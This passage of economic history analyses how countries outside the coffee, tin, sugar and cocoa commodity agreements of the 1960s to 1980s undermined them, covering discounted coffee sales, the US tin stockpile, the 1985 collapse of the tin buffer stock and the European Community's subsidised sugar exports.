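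| Guatemala | 1.0% | 17.6% | 56 |
| Colombia | 6.3% | 8.9% | 100 |
| Brazil | 14.5% | 11.9% | 82 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 15.2% | 10.0% | 90 |

Colombia's figure of 100 may be inaccurate, since Bohman and Jarvis say Colombia probably gave discounts too. They also think Colombia deliberately sold less to non-members than it could have, partly to support the agreement.

Events in 1986 support the view that quotas caused the discounts. Members suspended the quotas that February after a drought in Brazil. Sales to non-members fell to 6.9 million bags, and the discount shrank to about 9 percent. The drought may account for some of the fall in volume, because it left less surplus coffee to sell. It doesn't explain the smaller discount as easily, since a shortage raises the price for every buyer.

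Some of the cheap coffee came back into member countries, as it had in the 1960s. Bohman and Jarvis say this happened regularly but do not estimate how much came back. At the 1984 discount, a trader could buy coffee for $60 in a non-member country and sell it for $100 in a member country, before paying to ship it and get it past customs. Traders and roasters who followed the rules complained that they could not compete.

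How much the quotas raised prices for members is less clear. Bohman and Jarvis compare two estimates. Herrmann estimates that quotas raised the price by 47 percent in 1982 and 16 percent in 1983. Akiyama and Varangis find that quotas raised it by only 5 to 15 percent in most years from 1981 to 1985, and lowered it in 1984. They estimate that the 1986 price would have been 24 percent higher without the quotas of the preceding years. Exporters had built up extra stocks under the quotas and could sell them when the drought came.

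### The breakdown of 1989

Members brought the quotas back in October 1987, but the agreement was due to expire in September 1989. In February 1989 Akiyama and Varangis wrote that importers were frustrated mainly because the quotas were too rigid, both among countries and among types of coffee, and because non-members were getting large discounts.

The discounts did little direct harm to importing members, since a Polish buyer's cheap coffee did not raise the price in New York. But they made it obvious how much the agreement was costing consumers in member countries. Most of the benefit went to the Soviet bloc and oil-exporting countries, which was awkward for the United States because it had supported the agreement for Cold War reasons. American officials singled out Mexico's discounted sales as an example of what had to stop.

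Negotiators considered three ways of closing the gap:

- They could keep the existing system, require non-members to pay the member price, and watch exports and stocks more closely. Importers rejected this because exporters could still under-report prices or ship coffee secretly.
- They could apply one quota to sales everywhere, as the European Community proposed with the support of other importers. Most exporters objected that a larger total quota would simply send more coffee to members and lower the price there.
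- They could set separate quotas for the two markets after a two-year transition, with larger compulsory stocks in the meantime. Members would then have had to decide who got the new non-member quotas.

The third plan could have made exporters better off as a group. Suppose that in the earlier example non-members also had to pay $120 a bag and bought 25 bags instead of 40. X and Y would together earn the same $22,200 while producing 15 fewer bags. Y would earn $10,200 if it supplied 20 of the 25 bags, but only $9,000 if it supplied 10, which is less than it would earn with no agreement. X would have little reason to give Y the larger share, having sold only five bags to non-members to support the price.

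The restrictions in the member market benefited some coffee exporters far more than others. Bohman and Jarvis estimate that Indonesia's net gain from them was only $2.4 million, while its discounted sales were worth $24 million. For Brazil, the figures were $436.3 million and $16.4 million. These estimates assume a supply elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 1, Indonesia, Mexico and Costa Rica all lose from the restrictions. The precise amounts are therefore unreliable, but the contrast with Brazil and Colombia holds under both assumptions.

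Indonesia, Mexico and Costa Rica opposed the existing agreement in the negotiations and wanted larger quotas. Producers of mild arabica also argued that consumers were willing to pay a growing premium for their coffee over robusta. Colombia worked hard for a compromise. Brazil refused a smaller quota and seemed to think it could manage without the agreement. Bohman and Jarvis would not have predicted this, given Brazil's large estimated gains from the agreement. Members suspended the quotas in July. The average price fell from $1.34 a pound in the five years before the suspension to 77 cents in the five years after it.

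The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* blames the rise of Viet Nam for the breakdown of the coffee quotas in 1989, but Viet Nam's exports were then too small to have caused it. Members supplied an estimated 95 to 99 percent of world exports in the 1980s, which leaves about 1 to 5 percent for all outside producers together, including Viet Nam. The model that Akiyama and Varangis published five months before the breakdown covers 31 exporting countries and regions, and it does not list Viet Nam separately. Viet Nam's later growth did matter for attempts to raise prices after 1989.

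Outside consumers played a much larger part. They bought 18 percent of the world's coffee exports in 1981–85, at discounted prices that importing members resented. But members created the surplus themselves by giving fast-growing producers quotas that were too small and then failing to agree on new ones. Bohman and Jarvis think the division of quotas was the more basic problem and suggest that discounted sales may have been a necessary safety valve. Producers such as Indonesia could tolerate a small quota because they could sell the rest of their coffee elsewhere. When importers insisted on ending the discounts, they reopened the quota dispute that those sales had helped to contain.

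Bohman and Jarvis also speculate, less charitably, that importing governments that no longer wanted to pay high prices, but did not want to admit it, may have demanded a reform they knew exporters would struggle to accept. Soon after the quotas ended, Colombia, by then in a serious civil crisis, asked the United States to reconsider its position on the agreement.

### Which devices worked against outsiders

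Coggins considers the coffee agreement the most successful of five major commodity agreements, ahead of those for cocoa, sugar, rubber and tin. It had an unusually large membership and unusually strong quota enforcement, which makes it a good case for judging the measures that treaties used against non-members. Some of these measures have reappeared in draft AI treaties.

Participation thresholds were the weakest tool. The 1972 cocoa agreement took effect without the United States, once countries with about 70 percent of consumption had ratified it. A higher threshold would not necessarily have been safer, because if a treaty needs 80 percent of consumption, any country with more than 20 percent can block it by refusing to join, and can demand better terms for joining.

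Limits on imports from non-members were more effective, provided that members bought most of the product. Coffee met that condition. Tin only partly met it, so the limits on tin stopped Soviet sales but not Chinese ones. The wheat importers' promises to buy from members are harder to judge, because members' own surpluses and subsidies affected the price more in the late 1960s.

The coffee organisation banned sales to non-members at lower prices and tried to penalise them, with what Akiyama and Varangis call limited success. Customs officers in a member country such as the United States could check whether a shipment had a valid certificate, but nobody in a non-member country such as the Soviet Union had any reason to report that the coffee was too cheap. The organisation depended on figures from the exporting governments, which often arranged the discounts themselves.

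A few treaties tried to reward importers for joining instead. Under the 1968 sugar agreement, exporting members had to offer sugar to importing members at the ceiling price when the market went higher. The United States stayed out because it thought the terms too favourable to Cuba and the Soviet Union. It also had a separate import quota system that secured its supplies. The fifth tin agreement, drafted in 1975, allowed the council to recommend that producers serve member countries first in a shortage. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, this clause was apparently aimed at the United States. The United States joined that agreement, and the clause may have influenced its decision. But the council could only recommend this priority, and the American government still had more than 200,000 tons of tin in its stockpile at the end of 1974.

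## Tin, 1956–1985: the American stockpile, Bolivia's exit and Brazil's growth

Nearly every coffee exporter belonged to the coffee agreement, so the outsiders that mattered most there were buyers. The tin agreements had outsiders that could sell. The Soviet Union resold Chinese metal in the late 1950s, the United States began selling from a government stockpile in 1962, and Brazil became a large exporter in the 1980s. Governments signed six tin agreements in all:

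| Agreement | In force | Large countries outside | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1956–61 | United States, Soviet Union, China, Japan, West Germany | Producers paid for a buffer stock of 25,000 tonnes |
| Second | 1961–66 | United States, Soviet Union, China, West Germany | Japan joined; the stock shrank to 20,000 tonnes |
| Third | 1966–71 | United States, Soviet Union, China, West Germany | The council could borrow against its tin |
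| Fourth | 1971–76 | United States, China | The Soviet Union and West Germany joined |
| Fifth | 1976–82 | China, Brazil | The United States joined |
| Sixth | 1982–89 | United States, Soviet Union, Bolivia, China, Brazil | Consumers had to help pay for the stock |

### The first squeeze, 1957–60

By September 1958, when Soviet sales pushed the price below the agreement's floor, the buffer stock had bought 23,725 tonnes and had no money left. Producing members were also cutting their exports, to as little as 20,000 long tons a quarter (a long ton is 1,016 kilograms). Output outside the main communist countries fell from 158,200 long tons in 1957 to 114,000 in 1959, according to Witzig's *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, a 1981 study for the U.S. Bureau of Mines.

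Consumers outside the agreement helped to end this squeeze. Several agreed to restrict their imports of Soviet tin, and the United States refused it on the grounds that it was really Chinese. The council also negotiated a limit of 13,500 long tons on Soviet exports to non-socialist countries. Soviet exports dropped to almost nothing in the early 1960s as the Soviet Union and China fell out, which probably did more than the limit to solve the problem.

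The price stayed below the floor for only a month. Members had cut output so far that consumption exceeded production by 34,200 long tons in 1959, and by the middle of 1961 the council had sold all its tin. Mallory points out that although the buffer stock ran out of money in 1958, it had no bank debt and still owned its tin. Once the council could borrow against its tin, running out of money became much more dangerous.

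### The American stockpile

The United States started its tin stockpile just before the Second World War and greatly enlarged it during the Korean War. By 1955 it held 350,000 tonnes, which was enough to supply the world for two years and far more than it could justify on strategic grounds. It took part in the talks on the first agreement but would not join, because membership might have limited its freedom to manage the stockpile.

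The other governments first worried about what would happen when the United States stopped buying. In the first agreement, they predicted a "burdensome surplus" made worse by a drop in purchases for non-commercial stocks. By the second agreement, they were more worried that the United States would sell, and they asked for consultation and advance notice.

A consumer outside the agreement that holds a large stockpile is also a potential supplier. Sales from the stockpile lower the price as a new mine's output would, but the owner can choose when to sell. The United States generally sold small amounts when the price was high, so its sales worked much like a buffer stock's sales at the ceiling price.

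The American stockpile mattered most in the 1960s. Between 1962 and 1966, consumption outside the main communist countries exceeded production by about 124,000 long tons. The International Tin Council sold the last of its own tin in late 1963, just as the price was rising above the agreement's ceiling. After that, only the United States had a large reserve to sell. It sold about 93,000 long tons from 1962 to 1968, equal to about three-quarters of the 1962–66 gap. The average monthly price in London rose from £852 a ton in January 1963 to £1,584 in October 1964, then fell to about £1,200 by late 1966. That October, the United States agreed in principle to moderate its sales if they conflicted with the council's operations.

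The stockpile was less able to hold down the price in the commodity boom of 1973–74. The buffer stock shrank from about 10,000 tonnes in mid-1973 to 142 tonnes in early 1974, while the United States sold nearly 40,000 long tons in a year. The price in Penang, the main Malaysian market, still doubled between June 1973 and May 1974. The price fell after the American sales stopped, and Witzig attributes the fall mostly to the recession.

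*The International Tin Market and Public Policy* (Rogers, 1990) puts total American sales from 1962 to 1989 at 183,706 tonnes, more than the world produced in 1989. The economists Smith and Schink, whose results Witzig reports, simulated the market with and without the tin agreement. They found that the agreement made little difference to price swings, whereas the American stockpile reduced them substantially and made producers' income about a third less unstable. They also suggest that the agreement lasted as long as it did partly because the stockpile spared members difficult decisions about prices.

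A simulation depends on its assumptions about how buyers and miners would otherwise have behaved, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In 14 of the 19 years that Smith and Schink studied, the floor was more than 15 percent below the long-term price trend, so the council seldom had to defend it. The price spent 49 months above the ceiling during the first four agreements. Much of the restraint on high prices therefore came from an outsider, and the agreement had not yet had to defend a high floor through a long slump.

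### The United States joins, then leaves with Bolivia

The United States joined the fifth agreement for diplomatic reasons. A task force of government departments had voted against joining, and the Treasury expected no benefit. The State Department wanted better relations with developing countries, and President Ford sided with it. The Senate approved the agreement by 71 votes to 17. The United States kept its right to sell from the stockpile, but the agreement now required it to consult the council first.

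By 1979 the United States held 257 of the consumers' 1,000 votes, and together with Japan and West Germany it held exactly half. It opposed every proposal to raise the price range, and consumers defeated several of them. The floor still rose by 65 percent between May 1976 and March 1980. This increase was not yet reckless, because the market price had risen even faster and was above the ceiling.

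Bolivia thought the floor price was too low. Its tin lay in hard rock high in the mountains, the quality of the ore was declining, and its mines had the highest costs of any producing member. Tin provided almost half of its export earnings, according to Witzig. Bolivia hesitated for nearly a year before signing the fifth agreement. It voted against the price increase of July 1979 because it wanted a larger one. When the United States planned to auction up to 10,000 tonnes a year from the stockpile, Bolivia accused it of economic aggression.

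For the sixth agreement, the United States proposed a buffer stock of 70,000 tonnes, paid for by producers and consumers, with no export quotas. Producers wanted a stock of 30,000 tonnes and insisted on keeping quotas. They also proposed raising each country's minimum from 5 votes to 15, which would have cut the American total from 257 to 201 because there were many small consumers. The *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)* kept the minimum at 5, but the United States still stayed out.

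The final plan was for a stock of 50,000 tonnes. Members were meant to pay for 30,000 tonnes of it, split equally between producers and consumers, but they raised only 20,000. The absence of some listed countries explains almost the whole shortfall. The producers who joined had about 82 percent of listed production, and the consumers who joined had about 49 percent of listed consumption. At those shares, producers would have paid for 12,300 tonnes and consumers for 7,350, a total of 19,650.

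On the same basis, the American share of the missing tin was about 4,000 tonnes and Bolivia's was 2,400. Other absent consumers, including the Soviet bloc, accounted for about 3,600. Brazil's share was less than 200 tonnes because the country was still a small exporter when the negotiators drew up the lists.

Rogers gives a different figure, 62,823 tonnes, but this was the most tin that the buffer stock manager could control under the new agreement, not a measure of what members had paid. The stock also inherited tin from the fifth agreement, so it started with a lot of metal and little cash.

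Britain had doubts about an agreement without Bolivia, Brazil and the United States. It joined to keep some influence over producers and to improve relations with Malaysia, which had considered leaving to form a producers' cartel.

### Bolivia, China and Brazil outside the quotas

Bolivia's exit freed it from export quotas, but it was poorly placed to export more. Its output had been falling since 1977, and 1984 was one of its worst years. Mallory reports that the council's share of world production fell from 74 percent in 1980 to 52 percent in 1984. Bolivia had mined about 13 percent of the world's tin in 1978. If the 1980 figure includes Bolivia, then still a member, its exit alone accounts for more than half of the drop. Members' export cuts would also have lowered their share, so the drop probably overstates the growth in supply from outside the council.

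China and Brazil had more tin to offer, though the figures are patchy:

| Year | China (tonnes) | Brazil (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | | Mined about 200 |
| 1974 | Exported about 9,100 | |
| 1978 | Mined about 20,000; exported 4,000–5,000 | Mined about 7,000 |
| 1979 | | Mined 6,645 |
| 1983 | | Exported less than 9,520 |
| 1984 | World's fifth-largest producer | Exported 14,278; sixth-largest producer |
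| 1988 | | Mined 44,000 |

The Chinese figures for 1978 are rough because they come from Witzig's estimates of typical output and of the share that China exported. They show no increase in China's sales from 1974 to the end of the 1970s. Mallory singles out Brazil, not China, when he describes the extra exports that hurt the council in 1984.

Much of Brazil's growth came too late to have caused the collapse. In 1984 Brazil still mined less tin than Bolivia, whose output had fallen from about 30,000 tonnes in 1978. Brazil must therefore have mined less than 30,000 tonnes in 1984, so at least 14,000 of the 37,000 tonnes it added between 1979 and 1988 came after 1984. The true figure is probably higher, because Bolivia's output had been falling for six years.

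### The squeeze, 1982–85

World production had slightly exceeded consumption since 1978. In 1981, during the worst recession in fifty years, consumption fell to 85 percent of production. If output was still near its 1980 level of about 200,000 tonnes, roughly 30,000 tonnes went unsold that year.

Members made the surplus harder to manage. The United States, still a member, began selling heavily from its stockpile. Malaysia responded by secretly buying tin to push up the price, and admitted this only in 1986. The purchases encouraged mines everywhere to keep producing, and in late 1981 the council raised its price range again. The United States did not leave until the following year, so its exit can't have caused this decision.

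In April 1982 the council imposed export quotas to support the new floor. Members cut their exports by almost 40 percent for three years. The six producing members of the sixth agreement had mined about 130,000 tonnes in 1978, so a cut of that size would have kept roughly 50,000 tonnes a year off the market.

Other sellers replaced much of this tin. Brazil's exports rose by more than half in 1984, to 14,278 tonnes, over a tenth of world exports. Smugglers in South-East Asia sold about the same amount. Quotas applied only to countries that belonged to the agreement as producers. Britain and Canada belonged as consumers, so the quotas did not cover Britain's mines or the first Canadian tin mine, which was due to open in 1985.

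Brazil's exports grew by at least 7,600 tonnes between 1979 and 1984, even assuming it exported everything it mined in 1979. Adding about 14,000 tonnes of smuggled tin puts the leakage at nearly 22,000 tonnes, or a little over two-fifths of what members were holding back. Counting all of Brazil's exports, not just the growth, raises the share to just over half. Both estimates may be too high, because some smuggling went on before the quotas.

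Smuggling from member countries accounted for more of the leakage than Brazil's growth did, and persuading Brazil to join would not have stopped the smuggling. Members needed better enforcement at home, as with Argentina's excess wheat in 1934.

Brazil had good reason to refuse. It had stayed out of the fifth agreement because it feared that quotas would damage a young industry, though it took an active part in the talks for the sixth and Witzig thought it might join. The rule for dividing quotas would have hurt a country growing so quickly, because shares were based on the last year without controls, which was the year before April 1982. If Brazil's base had been the 6,645 tonnes it mined in 1979, a 40 percent cut would have left it with about 4,000 tonnes. By staying out, it was able to export more than three times that amount in 1984. An exception for new producers would have had to be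 very generous to allow as much.

As members' share of the market fell, they also had less to gain from restricting supply. Witzig reports short-run elasticities for tin of 0.42 for supply and between 0.1 and 0.5 for demand. These figures put the elasticity of residual demand between 0.3 and 0.8 when members have 74 percent of the market, and between 0.6 and 1.35 when they have 52 percent. By 1984, therefore, a higher price may have reduced members' revenue.

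### Buying tin with borrowed money

The buffer stock bought 51,665 tonnes of tin in 1982, 2,415 in 1983 and 6,727 in 1984. Once its cash ran low, the manager used methods that let him control more tin than members had paid for.

The simplest was to use tin as security for loans. According to Rogers, banks lent 70 to 75 percent of the value of the stock's tin. The manager spent the money on more tin and borrowed against that too. If a bank lends a fraction *r* of the value each time, £1 of cash eventually buys

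1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

pounds' worth of tin. At 75 percent, £10 million in cash could control £40 million of tin, with £30 million of debt. But a fall of 25 percent in the price would then make the tin worth no more than the debt.

The manager also agreed to buy tin at future dates, which supported the price without requiring full payment at once. In some deals a broker bought tin for immediate delivery and agreed to sell it back to the council later. The broker owned the tin in the meantime, so it was off the market but did not count towards the stock's official holdings. These purchases also helped keep up the price of the tin the council already owned, which made its finances look healthier and allowed it to borrow more.

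Members had little idea how much the council owed. They received only edited quarterly reports, months late, because the council thought the agreement's confidentiality rule required it to withhold much of the detail even from them. Britain and the European Community tried to get better reports in 1983, but members could not agree on a change.

The rising US dollar made the council's purchases more expensive. The floor price was in Malaysian ringgit, which moved with the dollar, while the council did most of its borrowing and London trading in pounds. In pounds, the floor rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985. When the dollar weakened against the pound in the spring of 1985, the London price fell, so the tin that secured the council's loans was worth less. The banks asked for more security and became reluctant to lend.

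### October 1985 and the Brazilian offer

In May 1985 the council's executive chairman warned members that the market could collapse and leave the council unable to pay its debts. The members could have lowered the floor, paid more into the stock, tightened the quotas or stopped defending the price. Canada and some other consumers wanted a lower floor. Malaysia refused and had enough votes to block any change that needed a two-thirds majority of producers. The council had only agreed, at the end of March, to let the manager trade below the floor while leaving the floor itself unchanged.

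Malaysia would have had this veto even if Bolivia and Brazil had joined the sixth agreement. It held 363 of the producers' 1,000 votes under the fifth agreement, when Bolivia was a member, and would have held about 350 under the sixth if every listed producer had joined. Either number was enough to block a two-thirds vote.

Producing countries were also reluctant to tighten quotas, because outsiders might sell more. They asked Brazil to restrain its exports or join the agreement, and it refused. In September the producers' own association agreed to prepare a plan to put £60 million into the stock. One country promised an early payment in October, but the money never came, and the council's banks froze its credit. On the morning of 24 October 1985 the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say that he was stopping for lack of funds. The exchange suspended tin trading that day.

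An audit then found that the council had gross liabilities of £897 million. It owed about a third of this to 16 banks and other financial institutions and the rest to metal brokers. It held 52,540 tonnes of tin in its own name and controlled another 26,845 tonnes in the names of banks and brokers. It had also agreed to buy 63,504 tonnes at future dates. After adjustment for contracts that already had a price, this left about 120,800 tonnes to sell, or eight months of world consumption. Even the 70,000-tonne stock that the United States had wanted in 1980 could not have held this much.

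Brazil again declined to help in November. By then the share price of Paranapanema, a Brazilian company and the world's largest private tin producer, had halved. Creditors and governments spent the winter negotiating a plan for a new company that would take over the council's tin and sell it over three years. Just before the final decision in March 1986, Paranapanema offered Thailand and Indonesia a cash contribution and a freeze on its production.

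The offer came too late to stop Indonesia and Thailand from vetoing the plan on 6 March. Indonesia objected to its £15 million share of the cost. The offer was also a smaller concession than it looked. Paranapanema had mined more tin in 1985 than all of Bolivia, so a freeze would have let it keep the market share it had gained while members were cutting their exports. As with the Dutch rubber producers in 1934, cooperation became more attractive to outsiders once they could no longer benefit from other countries' restrictions. The council's creditors sued it and its members, and settled in December 1989 for about 40 percent of their claims.

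### How much the outsiders explain

Mallory puts disagreement over the agreement's purpose first among the causes. Members could not decide whether it should steady the price for everyone or raise it for producers. He ranks the failure to control outsiders and smugglers second, followed by the voting rules, and treats exchange rates and futures trading as things that brought on the crisis. The amounts of tin involved give another way to compare some of these causes:

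| Source of pressure, and the council's response | Period | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Production in excess of consumption | 1978–83 | About 110,000 |
| American stockpile sales | 1981–83 | 13,000 |
| American stockpile sales | 1984–85 | 740 |
| All Brazilian exports | 1984 | 14,278 |
| Smuggling from South-East Asia | 1984 | About 14,000 |
| Buffer stock purchases | 1982–84 | 60,807 |

The rows overlap and cover different years, so they cannot be added together. But the dates show that outsiders were not the main reason the stock grew so large. The council made 85 percent of its 1982–84 purchases in 1982, and Brazil's exports were still below 10,000 tonnes in 1983. Weak demand and a floor price that members had just raised better explain those early purchases. American stockpile sales contributed, though the United States was still a member for about half of the period in which it sold the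 13,000 tonnes.

Brazil and the smugglers had more effect on what happened next, because they kept the council from selling the tin it had bought. If Brazil had exported 7,600 tonnes less in 1984, the council would hardly have needed to buy any tin that year. Without the smuggled tin, it could have sold about 7,000 tonnes instead of buying 6,727, or about 15,000 if Brazil had also exported that much less. Even at that rate, selling the 79,000 tonnes it held or controlled in October 1985 would have taken more than five years, and the council would have been paying interest on its loans throughout. These estimates assume the same price and the same legal exports by members.

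Larger contributions would also have given the council more time. The 10,000 tonnes that absent countries did not finance was slightly more than the council bought in 1983 and 1984 combined. With those contributions the council might have borrowed less, but it would still have owned a large amount of tin that it could not sell at the floor price.

Rogers explains that a price floor set too high does more damage than a ceiling set too low. When the market price rises past the ceiling, the council runs out of tin but has sold it at a profit. When the price falls below a floor that members are slow to lower, the council spends its cash on tin that it can later sell only at a loss. One commentator quoted by Mallory estimated that the council's support was worth £500 million to producers in 1984 alone, and its members had never provided nearly enough money to sustain support on that scale.

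High prices also encouraged buyers to use less tin. Brewers and soft-drink makers were already switching to aluminium cans, and manufacturers had learned to plate steel with a thinner layer of tin. In six large industrial countries, tinplate's share of tin use fell from 39 percent in 1976 to 28 percent in 1986. Bringing Brazil into the agreement would not have stopped this substitution, and a stronger cartel might have encouraged more of it.

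Borrowing and hidden trades determined how the agreement failed. When the buffer stock ran out of money in 1958, the price dropped below the floor for a month, but the council kept its tin until the market recovered. By 1985 the council had pledged its tin to banks and owed money across the London market. Mallory thinks the agreement might have survived with different exchange rates. It could probably have lasted longer, but only a recovery in demand or a lower floor accepted by members would have sustained it.

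Brazil's growth after the collapse suggests that the high floor price was not the main reason it expanded. By mid-March 1986 tin had fallen below £4,000 a tonne, less than the average cost of production in every country except Brazil. World output fell by 8 percent that year, but Brazil's held up and then kept growing. Companies may have planned some of the new capacity while the council was still supporting the price, but Brazil's costs were low enough that a lower floor would probably have slowed its expansion only a little.

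## Sugar and cocoa, 1972–1993: the European Community, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States stay out

The European Community, the trade bloc that later became the European Union, stayed out of the 1977 sugar agreement, whose members had accepted quotas. It expanded its sugar exports by subsidising them, whereas Brazil expanded its tin exports outside the tin agreement in the same years because it could mine tin cheaply. The United States stayed out of the cocoa agreements from the first one in 1972. Côte d'Ivoire (then usually called the Ivory Coast) refused to join in 1980 but joined in 1986, so cocoa is a rare test of whether bringing in a missing producer can rescue an agreement.

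### The Community and the 1977 sugar agreement

The 1977 sugar agreement took effect in January 1978. It set quotas on what exporting members could sell on the free market, which excluded special arrangements such as most of Cuba's sales to the Soviet bloc. Members also held stocks that they were supposed to release when the price was high.

The Community proposed terms for joining only towards the end of the negotiating conference, and a British minister said there had not been time to discuss them fully (Hansard, 1977). The treaty let the Community join later on special terms, and the agriculture minister hoped that talks on those terms would start soon (Hansard, 1977).

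But the Community had stayed out of the 1968 agreement too, so a crowded timetable can't be the whole explanation. The European Commission's *Negotiations for a New International Sugar Agreement* (1983) says the Community regarded both agreements as ineffective and harmful to its growers and consumers. The quota rules may also have deterred it. Quotas depended on past exports, and most members exported as much as they could in 1976 and 1977 to earn larger ones. The Community was only then becoming a net exporter, so a quota based on its past exports could have limited it to far less than it was about to sell.

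Hansard (1980) shows how quickly the European Community changed from a net importer of sugar to a net exporter. It had net imports of 582,000 tonnes in 1975–76, then net exports of 69,000 tonnes in 1976–77, 1,346,000 tonnes in 1977–78 and 976,000 tonnes in 1978–79.

Subsidies protected these exports from low prices. When the world price was below the Community's own price, the Community paid exporters a refund to keep them competitive, according to another ministerial answer (Hansard 1977). If the world price fell, the refund could rise, and exporters had no reason to sell less. Brazil complained to GATT that these subsidies had consistently exceeded the world price of sugar in recent years. It argued that they had given the Community more than a fair share of the trade and hampered the 1977 agreement.

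The agreement did little to cause this expansion. The world price was below the agreed minimum from January 1978 to September 1979, so members were not yet keeping the price high for the Community to exploit. As with the protected sugar growers of the 1930s, the Community's exports grew for domestic reasons but still reduced what members could sell.

A delegate's projection for 1981–82, in a GATT record of the subsidy dispute, put the Community's share of free-market exports at about 34 percent, up from 19 percent in 1978 and 1979. Its share of all world sugar trade would rise from 14 to 26 percent. Even if the Community stored as much sugar as it planned to, the delegate expected it to export about 5.1 million tonnes, 1.6 million more than in 1978 and 1979. (These are gross exports. The Community also imported 1.3 million tonnes a year from developing countries under a separate agreement,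 so its net exports were much smaller.)

### How much damage the Community did to the sugar agreement

By the Commission's count, the price was within the agreed range for only 12 of the first 60 months. In 1980 it rose to as much as twice the ceiling of 21 cents a pound, because members had too little sugar in stock to hold it down. By January 1983 it was 6 to 7 cents, about half the minimum of 13.

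Mahler (2009), in an article that first appeared in 1984 and went online in 2009, blames the failure primarily on the Community's expansion and not on the agreement's design. The Union of International Associations, which compiles an encyclopedia of world problems, also gives the absence of the largest free-market exporter as the essential reason. The Commission acknowledged that members largely blamed the Community's absence, but put it last in its own list of six problems. Its figures allow a rough comparison:

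| Pressure on the sugar market | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Members' export quotas in 1982, minus demand for their sugar | 4.4 |
| Fall in American, Canadian and Japanese imports, 1977–82 | 3.5 |
| Projected rise in Community exports, 1978–79 to 1981–82 | 1.6 |
| Rise in American re-exports by 1981 | At least 0.8 |

The first row compares quotas of 16.5 million tonnes with demand of 12.1 million. If that demand figure allows for sales by outsiders, keeping Community exports at their 1978–79 level would have closed a little over a third of the gap. The rest of the gap came from the members' own rules. Quotas were inflated from the start, a mistake in the treaty text raised them further, and the council could cut them by no more than 15 percent. Nine exporting members could not fill their quotas.

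The largest fall in demand also came from members. The United States, Canada and Japan had promised developing countries more access to their markets, but bought less sugar as they produced more isoglucose, a sweetener made from starch. The size of the fall is uncertain because 1977 imports may have been unusually high while exporters were competing for quotas. The Commission also had an obvious interest in blaming other countries. Even so, the figures don't support attributing most of the failure to the Community.

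The Community's absence probably did more harm than its tonnage alone would explain. According to the Commission, the agreement's members felt that the Community could do as it liked while they followed strict rules, which tempted them to do no more than the treaty required. When the price fell in 1981 and 1982, they took no radical action beyond their existing obligations.

The 1968 agreement had seemed to work even though neither the Community nor the United States had joined. In Hansard (1973), a British minister called it a major factor in raising the price from a very low level. He was defending an agreement Britain belonged to, however, and he did not separate its effect from that of a rising market. The Community also played a much smaller part in the export trade then than it did a decade later.

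By October 1981 the Community had become interested in joining a new agreement, probably in part because low world prices made each tonne of exports more expensive to subsidise. In 1983 the Commission proposed that ten large exporters, including the Community, should hold 5 to 6 million tonnes of sugar in national stocks. The Community would hold about 2 million. Middle-sized exporters would have quotas, and small exporters could sell freely up to a limit.

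This plan would have spared the Community the quotas it had refused in 1977, though the Community also offered to contribute heavily to the stocks. According to the Union of International Associations, the talks failed in 1983–84 because the main exporters could not agree on their own roles. The 1977 agreement was due to expire at the end of 1984, and its price controls lapsed with it.

### The United States and the first cocoa agreements

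The 1972 cocoa agreement combined export quotas with a buffer stock of up to 250,000 tonnes. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, the United States thought the agreement's price range was too high and doubted that the quotas and buffer stock could keep the price within it. In talks on a successor in 1975, the United States said any agreement must be "technically feasible, flexible, and nondisruptive to fundamental market forces", and it wanted one that would help cocoa production and consumption grow. It did not join the second agreement either, though it continued to supply statistics to the cocoa organisation.

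The market soon made the first objection look mistaken and the second look sensible. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Individual Commodity Agreements* (1977) gives the ranges for the 1970s, in US cents per pound:

| Range set in | Floor | Ceiling | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 23 | 32 | Above the ceiling once the agreement was in force |
| 1974 | 29.5 | 38.5 | Above the ceiling |
| 1975 | 39 | 55 | About 195–200 in August 1977 |
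| September 1977 | 65 | 81 | About 195–200 the month before |

The agreements could not hold the price down because the buffer stock had never had a chance to buy cocoa. American membership would not have changed this. The agreements mainly collected money. Members charged a levy of one cent a pound on cocoa and had accumulated $110 million by August 1977.

### Two refusals of the 1980 price terms

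Governments needed four conferences to negotiate the third cocoa agreement. The final text, the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1980* (1980), dropped export quotas and relied on a buffer stock. The agreement was meant to keep the price between 100 and 160 cents a pound. The buffer stock's manager had to buy cocoa when the price was 110 cents or lower and sell when it was 150 cents or higher.

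The difficult part was a rule for lowering these prices when the stock was buying too much:

1. If the stock bought more than 100,000 tonnes, after subtracting sales, within 12 months, both intervention prices fell by 4 cents. The lower one would go from 110 to 106.
2. If it then bought more than another 75,000 tonnes within 12 months, they fell by another 4 cents, which would take the lower one to 102.
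3. The council could stop either cut, but only with two-thirds of the votes cast by exporters and two-thirds of those cast by importers.

Importers could therefore allow a cut by not voting against it. The rule also provided for an increase when the stock sold large amounts, and it permitted no more than two consecutive cuts or increases in the first three years.

Côte d'Ivoire and the United States rejected this compromise. Their reasons appear in the French Senate's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'Accord international de 1980* (1982), a government bill to approve the agreement. Côte d'Ivoire objected in principle to any automatic rule that could lower the floor. The United States thought the initial floor of 110 cents was too high and the rule did not lower it enough.

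Côte d'Ivoire had a lot of cocoa to sell at whatever price the agreement supported. These are the treaty's export figures for the main producers and Malaysia, in thousands of tonnes:

| Exporter | 1975–76 | 1978–79 | Share of listed exports, 1978–79 | Four-year average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 213.6 | 325.1 | 28% | 22.5% |
| Brazil | 221.5 | 277.8 | 24% | 19.9% |
| Ghana | 404.3 | 240.4 | 21% | 26.4% |
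| Nigeria | 243.0 | 139.1 | 12% | 16.9% |
| Cameroon | 99.4 | 93.9 | 8% | 8.0% |
| Malaysia | 13.9 | 27.2 | 2% | 1.7% |

Two cuts in the floor price would have cost Côte d'Ivoire about $57 million a year at its 1978–79 level of exports, if the market price had fallen with the floor. According to the French bill, its production costs were also higher than those of Brazil and Malaysia, so it was less able to accept a lower price. It could not block a cut alone, because no country could hold more than 300 of the exporters' 1,000 votes.

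The case against a high floor price was that the world was producing too much cocoa. The French government described the surplus as structural and pointed out that manufacturers could replace some or all of their cocoa with other ingredients. A lower price might therefore be needed to increase consumption. American buyers also had reason to object, because a high floor would make their cocoa more expensive.

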